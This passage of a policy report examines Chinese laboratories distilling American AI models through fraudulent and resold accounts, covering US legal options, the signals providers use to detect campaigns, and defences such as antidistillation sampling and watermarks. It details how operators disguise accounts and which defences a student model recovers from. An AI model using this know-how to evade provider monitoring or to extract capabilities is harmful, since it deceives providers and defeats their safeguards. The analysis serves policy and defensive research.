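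Breaking a website's terms does not on its own violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), but returning after a ban can. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), an appeals court held Power Ventures liable for continuing to collect data from Facebook after Facebook had told it to stop and blocked its internet addresses. Operators who replace banned accounts within hours are doing something similar, though they could argue that the new accounts used the API as any customer would and did not break into anything.

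Fraud does not always require the victim to lose money. In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a contractor who had lied to win work, without finding that his client was worse off. The ruling would help a prosecutor pursue people suspected of distilling a model through subscriptions they had paid for, but the prosecutor would still have to persuade a court that a model's answers are property.

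Bringing anyone to trial is much harder. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* considers the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act a better fit than trade secret charges, but recommends against starting with either, because the United States could do little to enforce an indictment against someone in China.

### Microsoft's suit over resold access

The closest thing to a test case is a lawsuit Microsoft filed in December 2024 against the operators of "oai reverse proxy", a service that resold stolen credentials for OpenAI's models on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. Customers used the credentials to make sexual deepfakes of people who had not consented. The defendants Microsoft named were in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and the United Kingdom, which CNAS cites to illustrate how far such networks spread and how hard they are to shut down. A court order did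 allow Microsoft to seize a website the group relied on.

This case was easier than one against a laboratory would be, because the credentials plainly had been stolen from paying customers and Microsoft did not have to prove that anyone had trained a model. A suit against Alibaba or Moonshot would require Anthropic to show who controlled the accounts. Anthropic has evidence that could help, since over 3,500 accounts in the Alibaba campaign used the same prompt to extract Claude's reasoning, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026).

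Anthropic may have other reasons not to sue. It would probably have to give the defendant records that reveal how it detects distillation, and it might face questions about where its own training data came from. But a trial would also test the accusations, for which the evidence so far is largely the providers' own statements.

### The White House memo and the House bill

The government first responded formally on 23 April 2026, when Michael Kratsios sent federal agencies a memo known as NSTM-4. He wrote that the administration would work with American companies to identify distillation campaigns, build defences and find ways to punish offenders, according to The New Indian Express' *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*. The memo set a policy but did not penalise anyone or make distillation illegal.

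The day before, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had unanimously approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283), sponsored by the Republican Bill Huizenga. It would require the State Department to regularly identify who is extracting capabilities from American models and publish a list of them. The interagency committee that manages the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist, would then have to decide whether to add them. The bill would also authorise sanctions that freeze their assets.

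A report by the House Select Committee on China recommended referring cases to the Justice Department for possible prosecution, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*.

### Why a blacklisted company may still use an API

An American company needs a licence to send any item covered by US export rules to a company on the Entity List, and the Commerce Department can refuse licences by default. To add a company to the list, the government needs only "reasonable cause", based on specific facts, to believe that the company threatens American national security or foreign policy. According to Just Security, the published evidence against DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax meets this standard.

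Export controls cover items such as chips, software and technical data, but CNAS says the Commerce Department does not count cloud computing or answers from an API as controlled items. Listing a laboratory would make American companies more wary of it, but might not prohibit them from processing its requests.

The Commerce Department added Zhipu to its Entity List in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military, yet Anthropic says that Zhipu was still using Claude heavily in mid-2026. A company on the list can also work through affiliates. Just Security cites research showing that Chinese companies on the list have set up new, unrestricted subsidiaries within weeks. A rule extending restrictions to companies at least half owned by a listed one would have made this harder, but the United States suspended it until November 2026 as part of a trade truce.

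The Remote Access Security Act would close the legal gap by letting the Commerce Department regulate remote access to controlled technology, which CNAS interprets as including APIs that run models. But a ban on serving Zhipu would change little at Anthropic, which already refuses to serve Chinese companies and was deceived about who its customers were. The law would matter more for cloud platforms and services that route requests to many models, because they have less reason to investigate their customers.

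### Emergency economic powers

CNAS and Just Security call for the president to declare a national emergency under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law that lets him restrict dealings with foreign companies. The president could then forbid American companies to provide services to a foreign laboratory, or block its assets and cut it off from most business with Americans.

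CNAS and Just Security propose using these powers in different orders. CNAS proposes first blocking the assets of the intermediaries that resell access and forbidding American companies from running models for the laboratories. If the laboratories continued, their assets would be blocked too. Just Security proposes first putting the laboratories on the Entity List, then forbidding American cloud companies from supplying them with training compute and blocking the assets of the executives, engineers and proxy operators involved. The ban on training compute would put pressure on the laboratories but leave their API access open, whereas CNAS's ban on running models for them is aimed directly at that access.

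An order against API access could meet a legal obstacle, because the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) does not let the president restrict trade in "informational materials". Federal judges relied on that exemption in 2020 when they blocked a ban on TikTok. The Treasury's rules deny the exemption to material that did not exist before the transaction. That seems to describe a model's answer, but a court might have to decide whether it does.

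IAPS suggests a different law, the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022. It requires the president to impose at least five of 12 listed sanctions on foreigners responsible for serious trade secret theft. It also covers those who give them significant support, which could include proxy services. The government first used the law in February 2026. But it applies to distillation only if model outputs count as trade secrets, which is why Just Security prefers IEEPA.

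Any of these sanctions could provoke retaliation. Just Security's main concern is China's control of rare earth minerals. It recommends warning the laboratories before imposing sanctions and telling them what they must do to have the penalties lifted.

### What was in force by early December 2026

Most of these proposals were still proposals at the beginning of December.

| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
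| NSTM-4 | Issued 23 April 2026, with no penalties of its own |
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | Approved in committee on 22 April, not enacted |
| Remote Access Security Act | Passed by the House in January, not enacted |
| AI Cyber Defense Act | Introduced 22 October and sent to committee |
| Entity List additions for distillation | None reported |
| Emergency order on distillation | None reported |
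| Commerce rule on remote access to chips | In force since 19 November |

虎嗅网 appears to have confused the committee's vote on the Model Theft Act with one by the full House when it reported in July that the House had passed the bill. In mid-November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging the government to pass it and to put the laboratories on the Entity List. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) likewise found no listing over distillation as of 15 October. Bills lapse if Congress does not pass them by early January, and sponsors then have to start again. Democrats won both chambers in November (*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), but the committee's unanimous vote suggests the idea could survive a change of majority.

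Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote on 23 July that sanctions would be "on the table" where distillation amounted to theft of intellectual property, according to SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026). When Reuters asked the Commerce Department about the subject on 17 November, the department pointed to earlier statements of this kind, The Straits Times reported. The newspaper also says that distillation is not illegal.

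In November the government acted against Chinese companies over chips, not distillation. The new Commerce rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres that provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The threshold is equal to about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the rule also removed an earlier control on exports of model weights. On 23 November the department also put a Singapore-based unit of Alibaba on the Entity List. Eastland and Diaz's *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe* reports that the department cited the risk of chips being diverted, and that Alibaba denied diverting any.

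### What the laboratories did after the warnings

Terms and public accusations do not appear to have deterred the laboratories. Anthropic tightened its terms in September 2025 to exclude companies under majority Chinese ownership wherever they are based. In September 2026, seven months after first accusing Moonshot and DeepSeek by name, it attributed about seven times as many exchanges to Moonshot as before and about 80 times as many to DeepSeek. The first Alibaba campaign began on the day of the House committee's vote and continued for six weeks. *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (Ofonagoro, 2026) covered that campaign in June.

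These counts depend on what Anthropic detected, so part of the increase may come from better detection. Nobody can know how much the laboratories would have collected without the warnings. But a company that feared the consequences is unlikely to have increased its traffic this much, and the resellers seem to regard enforcement as a routine expense. CNAS found that CloseAI, a transfer station that claims Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent as clients, lists a "ban cost" among its operating costs.

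Severe sanctions remain untested. Zhipu's listing did not stop it from using American models, but it was listed for another reason, so its case is weak evidence of how a laboratory would respond to a penalty it could avoid by giving up distillation. The threat of such a penalty could deter laboratories if it put their computing power at risk. Moonshot expects the usual six months between its major releases to become 12 or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times. But Washington is already restricting that computing for other reasons, and a laboratory that expects to lose it anyway has less reason to give up distillation.

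### Whether broad rules would catch researchers

The main domestic objection to the Model Theft Act is that it relies too heavily on terms of service. These are private contracts that differ between companies and can change at any time, according to *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese report on the debate. If breaking them could lead to federal sanctions, a company could change what the government punishes by editing its terms. Critics want the law to apply only to cases that involve both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction, and to explicitly protect open-source developers and safety research.

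The bill's supporters can answer part of this objection. According to CNAS, the bill applies only to an "entity of concern" linked to a country of concern, so it would not cover an American university that broke OpenAI's terms. The objection is stronger against Benjamin Jensen's 2025 proposal to Congress. Jensen, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, proposed criminalising intentional distillation that violates terms of service. Without a limit on who could be prosecuted, such a law could cover academics whose work the providers have tolerated for years.

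Another bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology define distillation attacks together with industry and write voluntary standards for preventing them, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*. This approach would pose little risk to researchers, but it would not penalize distillation attacks.

Limiting the law to foreign companies does not protect a foreign company that the government wrongly accuses. Critics therefore want a public summary of the evidence for each name on the proposed list, so that the list does not rest on the AI companies' disclosures alone. The September advisory supports their case, because its list of the models DeepSeek had used is inconsistent with the dates it gives. That mistake did DeepSeek little harm, but a similar mistake on a sanctions list could cut a company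 off from its suppliers and banks.

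## Whether monitoring and altered outputs prevent distillation

With legal remedies largely untried, providers rely on their own defences. They monitor for accounts that seem to be collecting responses for training and close them, and they alter their models' outputs so that rivals can learn less from them. Monitoring has exposed several large campaigns, but only after the operators had collected millions of responses. Some changes to outputs work well in experiments, but the strongest also make the model worse for paying customers, and a student model can recover from the milder ones with further training.

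### Four kinds of signal

CNAS sorts the signs of a distillation campaign into four kinds. Prompt signals cover what a customer asks for and what the model returns, such as thousands of requests to grade answers or write out reasoning. Identity signals include an account's email address, payment card and age. Network signals show where requests come from and whether that fits the address on the account. Behavioural signals appear over time, for example when many accounts use the same prompt template or all switch to a new model soon after its release.

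The US agencies gave more specific signs of distillation in their September advisory. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* lists accounts that run nonstop and new subscriptions that reach their usage limit almost at once. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the agencies also described thousands to millions of queries on a single topic. Honest customers can produce all of these signs. A hospital might process its records overnight, and a company that tests its software every hour sends nearly identical prompts.

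Operators can disguise most of the signals by using accounts in other people's names, sending requests through other countries and mixing them with ordinary traffic. They cannot hide the prompts, because the model has to process them. The provider can therefore see what a customer is asking for even without knowing who the customer is, although a single prompt rarely reveals the purpose of the request.

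In February Anthropic said it had built classifiers, models that flag suspicious traffic, including some that recognise attempts to draw out Claude's reasoning. It said it had also built tools to find groups of accounts that act together.

### Who can see the signals

The companies that handle a request see different parts of it, and some have little reason to look. The table summarises CNAS's account.

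| Company | What it can see | Reason to stop distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | All four kinds of signal, for requests to its own API | Strong, because a rival could overtake it |
| Cloud host | All four kinds, for the models it hosts | Weaker, because it sells many developers' models |
| Commercial routing service | Its customers' accounts, locations and requests | Weak, because it earns more from more traffic |
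| Transfer station | Often all four kinds, if it forwards the requests itself | None, because it sells concealment |

When a customer uses Claude through Amazon's cloud, the request goes to Amazon, and Anthropic may see little or nothing of it. Amazon promises customers not to share their prompts or the model's responses with model developers. Businesses with confidential data have good reason to want that promise, but it can keep Anthropic from noticing a distillation campaign. CNAS adds that contracts between clouds and developers can leave it unclear who has to prevent distillation. The large clouds also host open-weight models from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, so they would lose less than Anthropic if those laboratories caught up.

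Routing services such as OpenRouter give software developers a single API for many companies' models. These services can send requests under their own credentials, so the company running the model sees OpenRouter rather than the customer. OpenRouter holds the records linking requests to customers but has no obligation to share them. It offers an optional setting that limits requests to models whose developers permit distillation, which helps customers who want to follow the rules. Customers can also run free routing software on their own machines, in which case no outside company holds the linking records.

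Many people in China use transfer stations to get help with coding, translation or writing. CNAS found that the leading reseller of Claude access on Chinese shopping platforms had completed more than 50,000 transactions. A laboratory's requests can pass through the same accounts as these customers' requests, which makes its pattern hard to detect. Closing the accounts also cuts off people who were not distilling, though they were breaking Anthropic's regional rules.

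### How a good detector can be wrong most of the time

Fraud is rare compared with honest use, so even an accurate detector accuses mostly honest customers. In an invented example, a provider has 10 million accounts, of which 20,000 are fraudulent. Its detector catches 95% of the fraudulent accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the others. That comes to 19,000 fraudulent accounts and 99,800 honest ones:

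share of flags that are right = 19,000 / (19,000 + 99,800) ≈ 16%

About five in six of the flagged customers have done nothing wrong. For the detector to catch 95% of the fraud and be right in nine flags out of ten, it could wrongly flag only about one honest account in 4,700.

Linking accounts can make detection more accurate. Suppose the provider next checks whether each flagged account shares a payment method and a schedule with many other flagged accounts. If 80% of the fraudulent accounts and 2% of the honest ones do, 15,200 fraudulent accounts and about 2,000 honest ones remain. About 88% of the remaining accounts are then fraudulent, but the provider has let another 3,800 fraudulent accounts go.

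This improvement depends on honest accounts rarely looking alike, but colleagues at one company may share a payment card, an office network and a nightly schedule. If the second check also flagged 20% of the honest accounts flagged by the first, instead of 2%, the provider would be right only 43% of the time. It would then need a person to examine each group of accounts, or a different kind of evidence, such as an unusual prompt that appears in all of them.

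Anthropic's public accusations rest on links of this sort, but these take time to appear, and the operators collect responses in the meantime. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* concludes from the public reports that providers probably detect campaigns spread across many requests only after the fact, and calls for real-time methods. Muennighoff and colleagues greatly improved a model's mathematical performance with only 1,000 reasoning traces, so a laboratory could obtain a useful set before any pattern was visible.

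### Sharing signals between companies

When an operator splits a campaign across several providers and clouds, each company sees only a small part of the pattern. Anthropic says it shares technical indicators with other laboratories, cloud companies and the authorities. CNAS argues that this sharing is slower than it should be because company lawyers worry about two bodies of law.

Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and companies that jointly decide which customers to suspect could appear to be colluding. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats should not raise antitrust concerns, and Congress passed an exemption the following year. Distillation only partly fits this precedent because it abuses a commercial service without malware or a break-in.

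The Stored Communications Act limits what a provider may disclose about its customers' messages and records, with an exception for protecting the provider's own rights or property. It is unsettled whether this exception covers ongoing information sharing across the industry. CNAS wants the government to confirm that companies may share account details, network origins and patterns of use, but not the content of prompts or personal information about legitimate users.

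AI providers could still compare prompts by exchanging hashes. A hash is a short code that a program computes from a text. The same text always gives the same code, but the code doesn't reveal the text. If two providers recorded the same hash, they would know that both had received the same prompt. Technology companies already use a shared database of hashes to find and remove terrorist material.

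An ordinary hash changes completely when one word changes. This is a bigger problem for detecting campaigns that send thousands of variations on a prompt than for detecting terrorist videos, which people often repost as exact copies. Providers would need a method that gives similar codes to similar texts, but it would also match more honest customers by accident.

CNAS suggests that the Frontier Model Forum host such an exchange, but xAI was not a member in June, and CNAS thinks routing services should take part too. The NSA, CISA and FBI also called on companies to correlate activity across developers, clouds and routing services. SecureWorld points out that the agencies did not specify who should organise this or what legal protection participants would have.

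### Hidden and summarised reasoning

Hiding or summarising a model's reasoning is already a standard defence against distillation. It also prevents honest customers from following how the model reached an answer or finding the step where it went wrong.

In *Distillation Defenses*, researchers at Oxford and Tübingen tested how well showing summaries instead of full traces protects against distillation. They trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to solve mathematics problems, one on a teacher's full traces and another on material they had prepared from summaries and final answers. The second copy did worse at first. After both went through reinforcement learning, the researchers found essentially no gap on the harder tests, and both did better than a copy trained with reinforcement learning alone. Further experiments with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini gave similar results.

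This is probably because reinforcement learning can build on even occasional successes, so a defence that leaves the student less accurate after fine-tuning may delay it without limiting the accuracy it eventually reaches. The researchers knew of no earlier study, inside or outside the companies, that had tested a defence after reinforcement learning. Anthropic's August evaluation had not tested this either.

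These experiments tested only small student models on mathematics, so they do not show how well summaries protect a leading model's coding skills. The researchers expect a similar result for coding, because an agent reveals a lot through its actions and intermediate messages.

A provider could remove more information, but customers often want the same information that a student model would learn from. A mathematician who asks for a proof needs the steps, and so does a laboratory that wants to train a model to write proofs. Summarizing a model's raw reasoning still has some value because it makes a laboratory do extra work and reduces the chance of revealing a password or an access key.

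### Antidistillation sampling

If a provider could make its model's reasoning useless for training other models, it could let customers read that reasoning again. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) proposes doing this by changing how the model chooses tokens. A model often has several reasonable next tokens, and the method favours those that would most harm a student model trained on them.

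The provider doesn't know which student a rival will train, so it uses a small model of its own, the proxy, as a stand-in. It first calculates how to adjust the proxy's parameters so that the proxy gets worse at a chosen task, such as solving mathematics problems. It then keeps two versions, the original and one with a slight adjustment in that direction. Each possible next token v gets a score:

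Δ(v) = [log r′(v) − log r(v)] / ε

Here r(v) is the probability that the original proxy gives the token, r′(v) is the probability that the worsened proxy gives it, and ε is the size of the adjustment. If the worsened proxy favours a token, training on that token tends to make the original proxy worse too. The teacher picks its next token with a probability proportional to

exp( log p(v) / T + λ × Δ(v) )

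where p(v) is the teacher's own probability, T is the temperature and λ sets the strength of the defence. Suppose the teacher gives two tokens probabilities of 60% and 40% at a temperature of 1, and λ × Δ is −0.5 for the likelier token and 0.5 for the other. The probabilities become 36% and 64%. The extra cost is two runs of the small proxy for each token.

Savani and colleagues tested antidistillation sampling on school mathematics, with a 7-billion-parameter teacher and a student from a different model family than the proxy. When they instead degraded the teacher's text by raising its temperature, the teacher's accuracy had to fall to 20% before the student did worse than it had without distillation. Antidistillation sampling harmed the student as much while the teacher still got 70% of the problems right.

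That is a large improvement on random noise, but few customers would pay for a model that gets three school problems in ten wrong. The published examples look worse than one would expect from the score. At about 71% accuracy, the teacher answers a question about the price of paintings with a string of unrelated words and an apology that it can't help with sales calculations, then solves the problem correctly. At a milder setting with 82% accuracy, the solution is readable apart from a slip and a few stray words.

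*Distillation Defenses* tests a method of altering a teacher's outputs at three strengths, which cut a small teacher's performance by 10%, 30% and 86%. After reinforcement learning, students trained on text from the two milder settings did almost as well as one trained on unaltered text, and better than one that had never had a teacher. Only the strongest setting did lasting harm to the student, and it also left the teacher of little use to anyone. The researchers think that even a 10% loss in performance would be too much for a commercial product.

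### Later methods that rewrite the reasoning

Researchers have since tried to disrupt the student model's training more while degrading the text less visibly. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) notes that reasoning traces often contain self-talk that conveys little about the problem but is hard for a student model to predict. The method rewrites the whole trace to disrupt training, and human judges and similarity measures indicated that the rewritten traces kept the information.

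*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) reports that rewritten traces reduced a student model's accuracy to about 10%, close to random guessing, on MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test with up to ten options per question. A version that replaced only 30 individual tokens had little effect.

If a student does no better than chance, its developer can also tell that something is wrong with the data. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) therefore alters only the few parts of a trace that influence the student most, leaving the rest coherent. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) returns to changing how tokens are chosen and aims to keep the reasoning fluent for customers.

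These methods may improve on Savani and colleagues' original, but a student's low score straight after fine-tuning is no longer strong evidence that a defence works. Each method would need to hold up when the student goes on to reinforcement learning, a test that the milder settings of antidistillation sampling failed. The methods also protect reasoning shown to customers, and the leading American providers already withhold most of their models' reasoning. To protect ordinary answers and computer code in the same way, a provider would have to alter the product itself.

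### Watermarks that a student inherits

A watermark doesn't stop a student from learning, but it can help to show where the student's training data came from. In a common design, a secret key divides the vocabulary into two halves before each token, called green and red, and the model slightly favours green tokens. A reader notices nothing. Someone with the key can count the green tokens in a text and compare the count with chance:

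z = (G − N/2) / √(N/4)

G is the number of green tokens and N is the total number of tokens. If 130 of 200 tokens are green, z is about 4.2. A value at least that high would occur by chance in roughly one in 90,000 texts.

A student trained on watermarked text picks up a slight preference for green tokens, which the provider can look for in the student's output. If the student chose green tokens 51% of the time, the provider would need about 45,000 tokens to reach the same confidence. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) found that they could detect this preference with high confidence in an open-weight student even when only 5% of its fine-tuning text was watermarked.

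A positive result would help show that a laboratory trained on the outputs it collected, which is the weakest point in the providers' accusations. The leading Chinese laboratories publish most of their models' weights, so an American provider could run the test without asking for access. But the providers have not cited a watermark in any of their public accusations against these laboratories.

The test has practical limits. *Distillation Defenses* notes that subtle patterns in text often disappear when someone rephrases it. Computer code and mathematics carry weaker watermarks because they leave a model little choice of tokens. If the teacher only grades or filters the student's data, the student has no watermarked text to imitate. A student can also inherit a watermark from public web pages or another company's model, so finding one would not prove that the student's developer had opened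 fraudulent accounts.

### Altered responses for suspected accounts

A provider can avoid harming most customers by altering responses only for accounts it suspects. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend doing this subtly, so that the people running those accounts gain less. According to Help Net Security, the suggestions include limiting the depth of reasoning, reaching correct answers by different routes, varying the style and quietly sending requests to a less capable model. The agencies advise providers not to tell the people running the suspected accounts, but to inform safety researchers and outside evaluators when a model changes.

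Neither article cites a measurement of how much these changes reduce a student's gain. Some may have little effect. A student could benefit from several correct routes to the same answer, and in Lambert's experience the strongest model is often not the best teacher. Shallower reasoning is more likely to reduce the gain, especially on problems that the student cannot yet solve.

The agencies also mention differential privacy, which adds controlled noise to a model's outputs and makes them less accurate. Computer scientists developed it to conceal whether a dataset includes a particular person. A skill such as debugging depends on many examples rather than one record, so noise strong enough to conceal the skill would probably spoil the answers for every user.

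Altered outputs are hard to keep secret. The agencies say that the Chinese companies check response quality for signs of such countermeasures and switch to other routes when a provider blocks them. A provider can only hope that the poorer responses go unnoticed long enough to spoil some of the training data.

Altered outputs harm customers whom the provider wrongly suspects. In the invented example, a provider that acted on every flag would secretly give worse answers to 99,800 honest accounts. Unlike a banned customer, who can appeal, a customer who secretly receives a weaker model may rely on its answer and make a bad decision. SecureWorld adds that large customers and companies that run benchmarks can look like distillers, and that honest heavy users may now wonder whether their provider has downgraded them. Altered responses are much easier to justify after a provider has linked a group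 of accounts and a person has reviewed the evidence.

### What the defences achieved in 2026

Anthropic's clearest success was finding MiniMax's distillation campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. Anthropic learned a lot about how such operations work, but MiniMax had collected more than 13 million exchanges by the time Anthropic disclosed the campaign.

On 23 February Anthropic announced better detection, wider sharing of signals and stricter checks on the most commonly abused types of account. The first campaign it attributed to Alibaba began two months later, on 22 April. Anthropic's count for Alibaba from May to July was more than five times its count for that first campaign, and the highest it has reported for any laboratory.

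The defences therefore did not prevent collection on a very large scale. They may have reduced it, but nobody knows how much Alibaba would have collected without them. OpenAI stopped the activity it partly linked to Moonshot within about four days of the surge in late July. Moonshot reportedly turned to models from Google and Meta when OpenAI's and Anthropic's became harder to distil, which suggests that the defences had an effect but also that a laboratory can switch to other companies' models. If The Information's sources are right, DeepSeek and Moonshot were still getting useful outputs from OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, in the autumn.

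The number of accounts a provider closes is a poor measure of its success in preventing distillation. If each account lasts for 1,000 exchanges, an operator who loses 100 accounts a day still collects 100,000 responses a day. Closing each account after 100 exchanges would cut this to 10,000, unless the operator opened ten times as many accounts. Providers could publish more informative figures by reporting how long a fraudulent account typically lasts.

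If bans made access to American models scarce, grey-market resellers would have to charge more. In September SecureWorld, citing the advisory, reported that transfer stations were selling access at a fraction of the official price. Low prices may partly reflect stolen credentials or shared subscriptions, but they do not suggest that resellers had much trouble finding new accounts.

### Purchased conversations and second-hand distillation

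Even perfect detection of fraudulent accounts would not stop a laboratory from buying records of genuine conversations, as SenseTime allegedly did. A transfer station that forwards requests can see the prompts and responses, and could keep and sell them. Anthropic can reduce this supply by closing resellers' accounts, but it cannot recall records that someone has already copied.

Laboratories can also pick up a distilled skill from one another's open-weight models. CNAS cites the researcher Kai-Shen Huang, who calls this a distillation cascade. American providers see none of the traffic, because the other laboratories can run these models on their own computers.

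Second-hand distillation may lose some of the original model's capability, because a student can pass on only what it has acquired. But it has a technical advantage, because published weights give a laboratory the full token probabilities that an API customer usually lacks.

The cascade also makes partial success less valuable. If a provider has a 90% chance of stopping each of seven laboratories, and the outcomes are independent, its chance of stopping all seven is 0.9⁷, or about 48%. At least one laboratory is therefore slightly more likely than not to succeed, and if it publishes its model's weights, the others can learn from that model. The provider would still have delayed the others, because they would have to wait for the release.

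### Identity checks and restricted release

A stricter provider would verify its customers' identities before serving them. The US agencies recommend stronger identity checks, and CNAS wants the government to develop guidance on verifying business customers, particularly for smaller AI companies with few defences of their own. CNAS also wants the NSA to tell providers which organisations are behind disguised accounts, which providers often can't discover from their own records.

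Identity checks work mainly by making each account more expensive. If a check added $100 to the cost of a false account, 25,000 accounts would cost an extra $2.5 million. That is a noticeable addition to the few million dollars the responses might cost. Limiting how much a new account can use would strengthen the effect, because an operator would need more accounts to collect the same number of responses.

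The checks also require honest users to give up privacy and some of their time, and people without the right documents could lose access. Nor can the checks show what a verified customer later does with the responses. Anthropic already refused to serve Chinese companies when it tightened verification in February, but it later reported thousands of fraudulent accounts, so the new checks either failed or left other ways to get access.

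Restricting what a model will do has a better record, although the evidence is a single case. Anthropic's safeguards stop Claude Fable 5 from answering many questions about cybersecurity. *Distillation Defenses* cites Anthropic's report that these safeguards defeated a rival's attempt to use Fable to improve its own model's cyber skills, and considers the loss to honest users a sensible trade-off in cybersecurity. The safeguards did not depend on identifying the rival, because the responses did not contain the skill it wanted.

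The same approach would be ruinous for ordinary programming, which is among the main things customers pay to use Claude for and the campaigns tried to collect. A provider could instead offer its best coding model only to a few companies it knows well. It would give up most of its customers while the restriction lasted, and a competitor with a similar model could take them by selling to everyone.

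## What distillation does to a strategy of denying computing power

Chinese laboratories have kept collecting the outputs of American models despite the providers' defences, so US officials have to assume that some distillation will continue when they plan chip controls. How much this weakens the controls depends on whether officials want to keep a capability from China altogether, delay China in getting it, or limit how many copies of a capable model China can run.

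### Keeping a capability out of reach

In January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released R1, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for denying China chips in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He predicted that AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" would take millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars to build, and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China could not get millions of chips, he argued, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, at least for a time.

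Amodei did not think R1 showed that the controls had failed. DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 advanced chips, worth around $1 billion, and he doubted that the controls were designed to stop purchases of that size. Smugglers can hide $1 billion of trade, but he thought they would struggle to hide $10 billion or $100 billion.

If training a frontier model takes millions of chips, distillation alone does little to help a developer without them. The developer can't collect a model's outputs until someone has built that model, and it still needs a strong pretrained model of its own. But the requirement shrinks over time. Amodei guessed that better methods and hardware were cutting the cost of a given level of capability by about a factor of four each year. On that trend, a model that costs $10 billion to train would cost $2.5 billion a year later and about $160 million after three years. The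 cost would also fall for a country without the newest chips, but more slowly.

Efforts to keep a given level of AI capability from China can therefore only delay China, and the benefit is temporary unless the United States can use the delay to gain a lasting advantage. *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute*, published by the Washington think tank CEPA, predicts that China will reach advanced AI "probably within a handful of years" whatever the United States does.

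### What a shorter lag is worth

Amodei's rate also gives a rough way to convert a saving in computing into time. If distillation cuts the cost of reaching a capability by a factor of k, a laboratory with a fixed budget can afford it sooner by

months gained = 12 × log k / log 4

A twofold saving in computing power is equivalent to six months, and a threefold saving, which fits Epoch AI's guess of a severalfold gain, to about nine and a half months. Both the rate and the saving are guesses, and the formula leaves out the time that research and training take. The formula also applies only to capabilities that a teacher model already has, so the saving can't put a follower ahead of the leader.

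If the lag falls from seven months to four, China reaches every threshold three months sooner. This one-time gain can look like the start of a trend. A follower whose lag shrank by three months over a year would make 15 months of the leader's progress in 12. If that rate continued, the follower would catch up with the leader 16 months later. Distillation alone could not sustain that rate, because the follower has to wait for each new teacher model, then collect its outputs and train on them.

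Three months may matter little in commercial competition. A customer who wants the best coding model can buy the leader's next one, and the follower has to catch up again. But the leader loses some income if it can charge a premium only until a cheaper model matches its product. Just Security argues that American laboratories need their capabilities to stay exclusive to recover the billions they spend on training.

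The three months matter much more for a dangerous capability, because a rival needs to reach it only once. Suppose a new American model can find and exploit flaws in the software that runs power grids, and the grid operators need six months to repair them. If Chinese models lag by seven months, the operators finish a month before a Chinese model can find the same flaws. A four-month lag leaves the grids exposed for two months, and a better American model the following year would not undo an attack made in that time.

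If the Chinese laboratory publishes its model's weights, other countries gain the capability too. In *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, Wildeford and Bearman cite an analysis which found that Russian military developers were adapting Chinese open-weight models for use in Ukraine.

This example assumes the follower can learn the dangerous skill from the teacher's outputs. If a provider's safeguards keep that skill out of the responses, as Anthropic says Fable 5's did, distillation may shorten the follower's lag in ordinary programming more than its lag in hacking. The protection would be incomplete, because a model that gets better at writing software probably also gets better at finding flaws in software.

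### Limiting how many copies China can run

A country that has matched a frontier model may still lack the computing power to run its own model widely. An October 2025 Federal Reserve analysis, cited by Just Security, found that the United States had about 74% of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and China 14%. If the two countries' models were equally good and needed the same computing power per copy, the United States could run about five times as many copies. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* finds that the controls have not prevented Chinese laboratories from building highly competitive models, but may make it harder to deploy them at scale.

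Distillation reduces the disadvantage of having less computing power by moving skills into smaller models. DeepSeek's distilled model with 7 billion parameters needs about a fifth of R1's computing per token, though it is much weaker at competition mathematics. That loss may be acceptable in a factory that only needs a model to sort fault reports. Eight Chinese government agencies included guidance on distillation in a policy package for manufacturing in January 2026, according to NDTV.

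American providers can't stop Chinese companies from using distillation by closing their accounts, because those companies can distil their own large models. American companies can shrink their models too, so the five-to-one ratio need not change. But some jobs need only a limited number of copies of a model. Once China has enough computing power for its factories, extra American chips don't make those factories less productive. The ratio matters more for work that keeps benefiting from additional copies, which may include AI research.

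### Whether a follower can overtake

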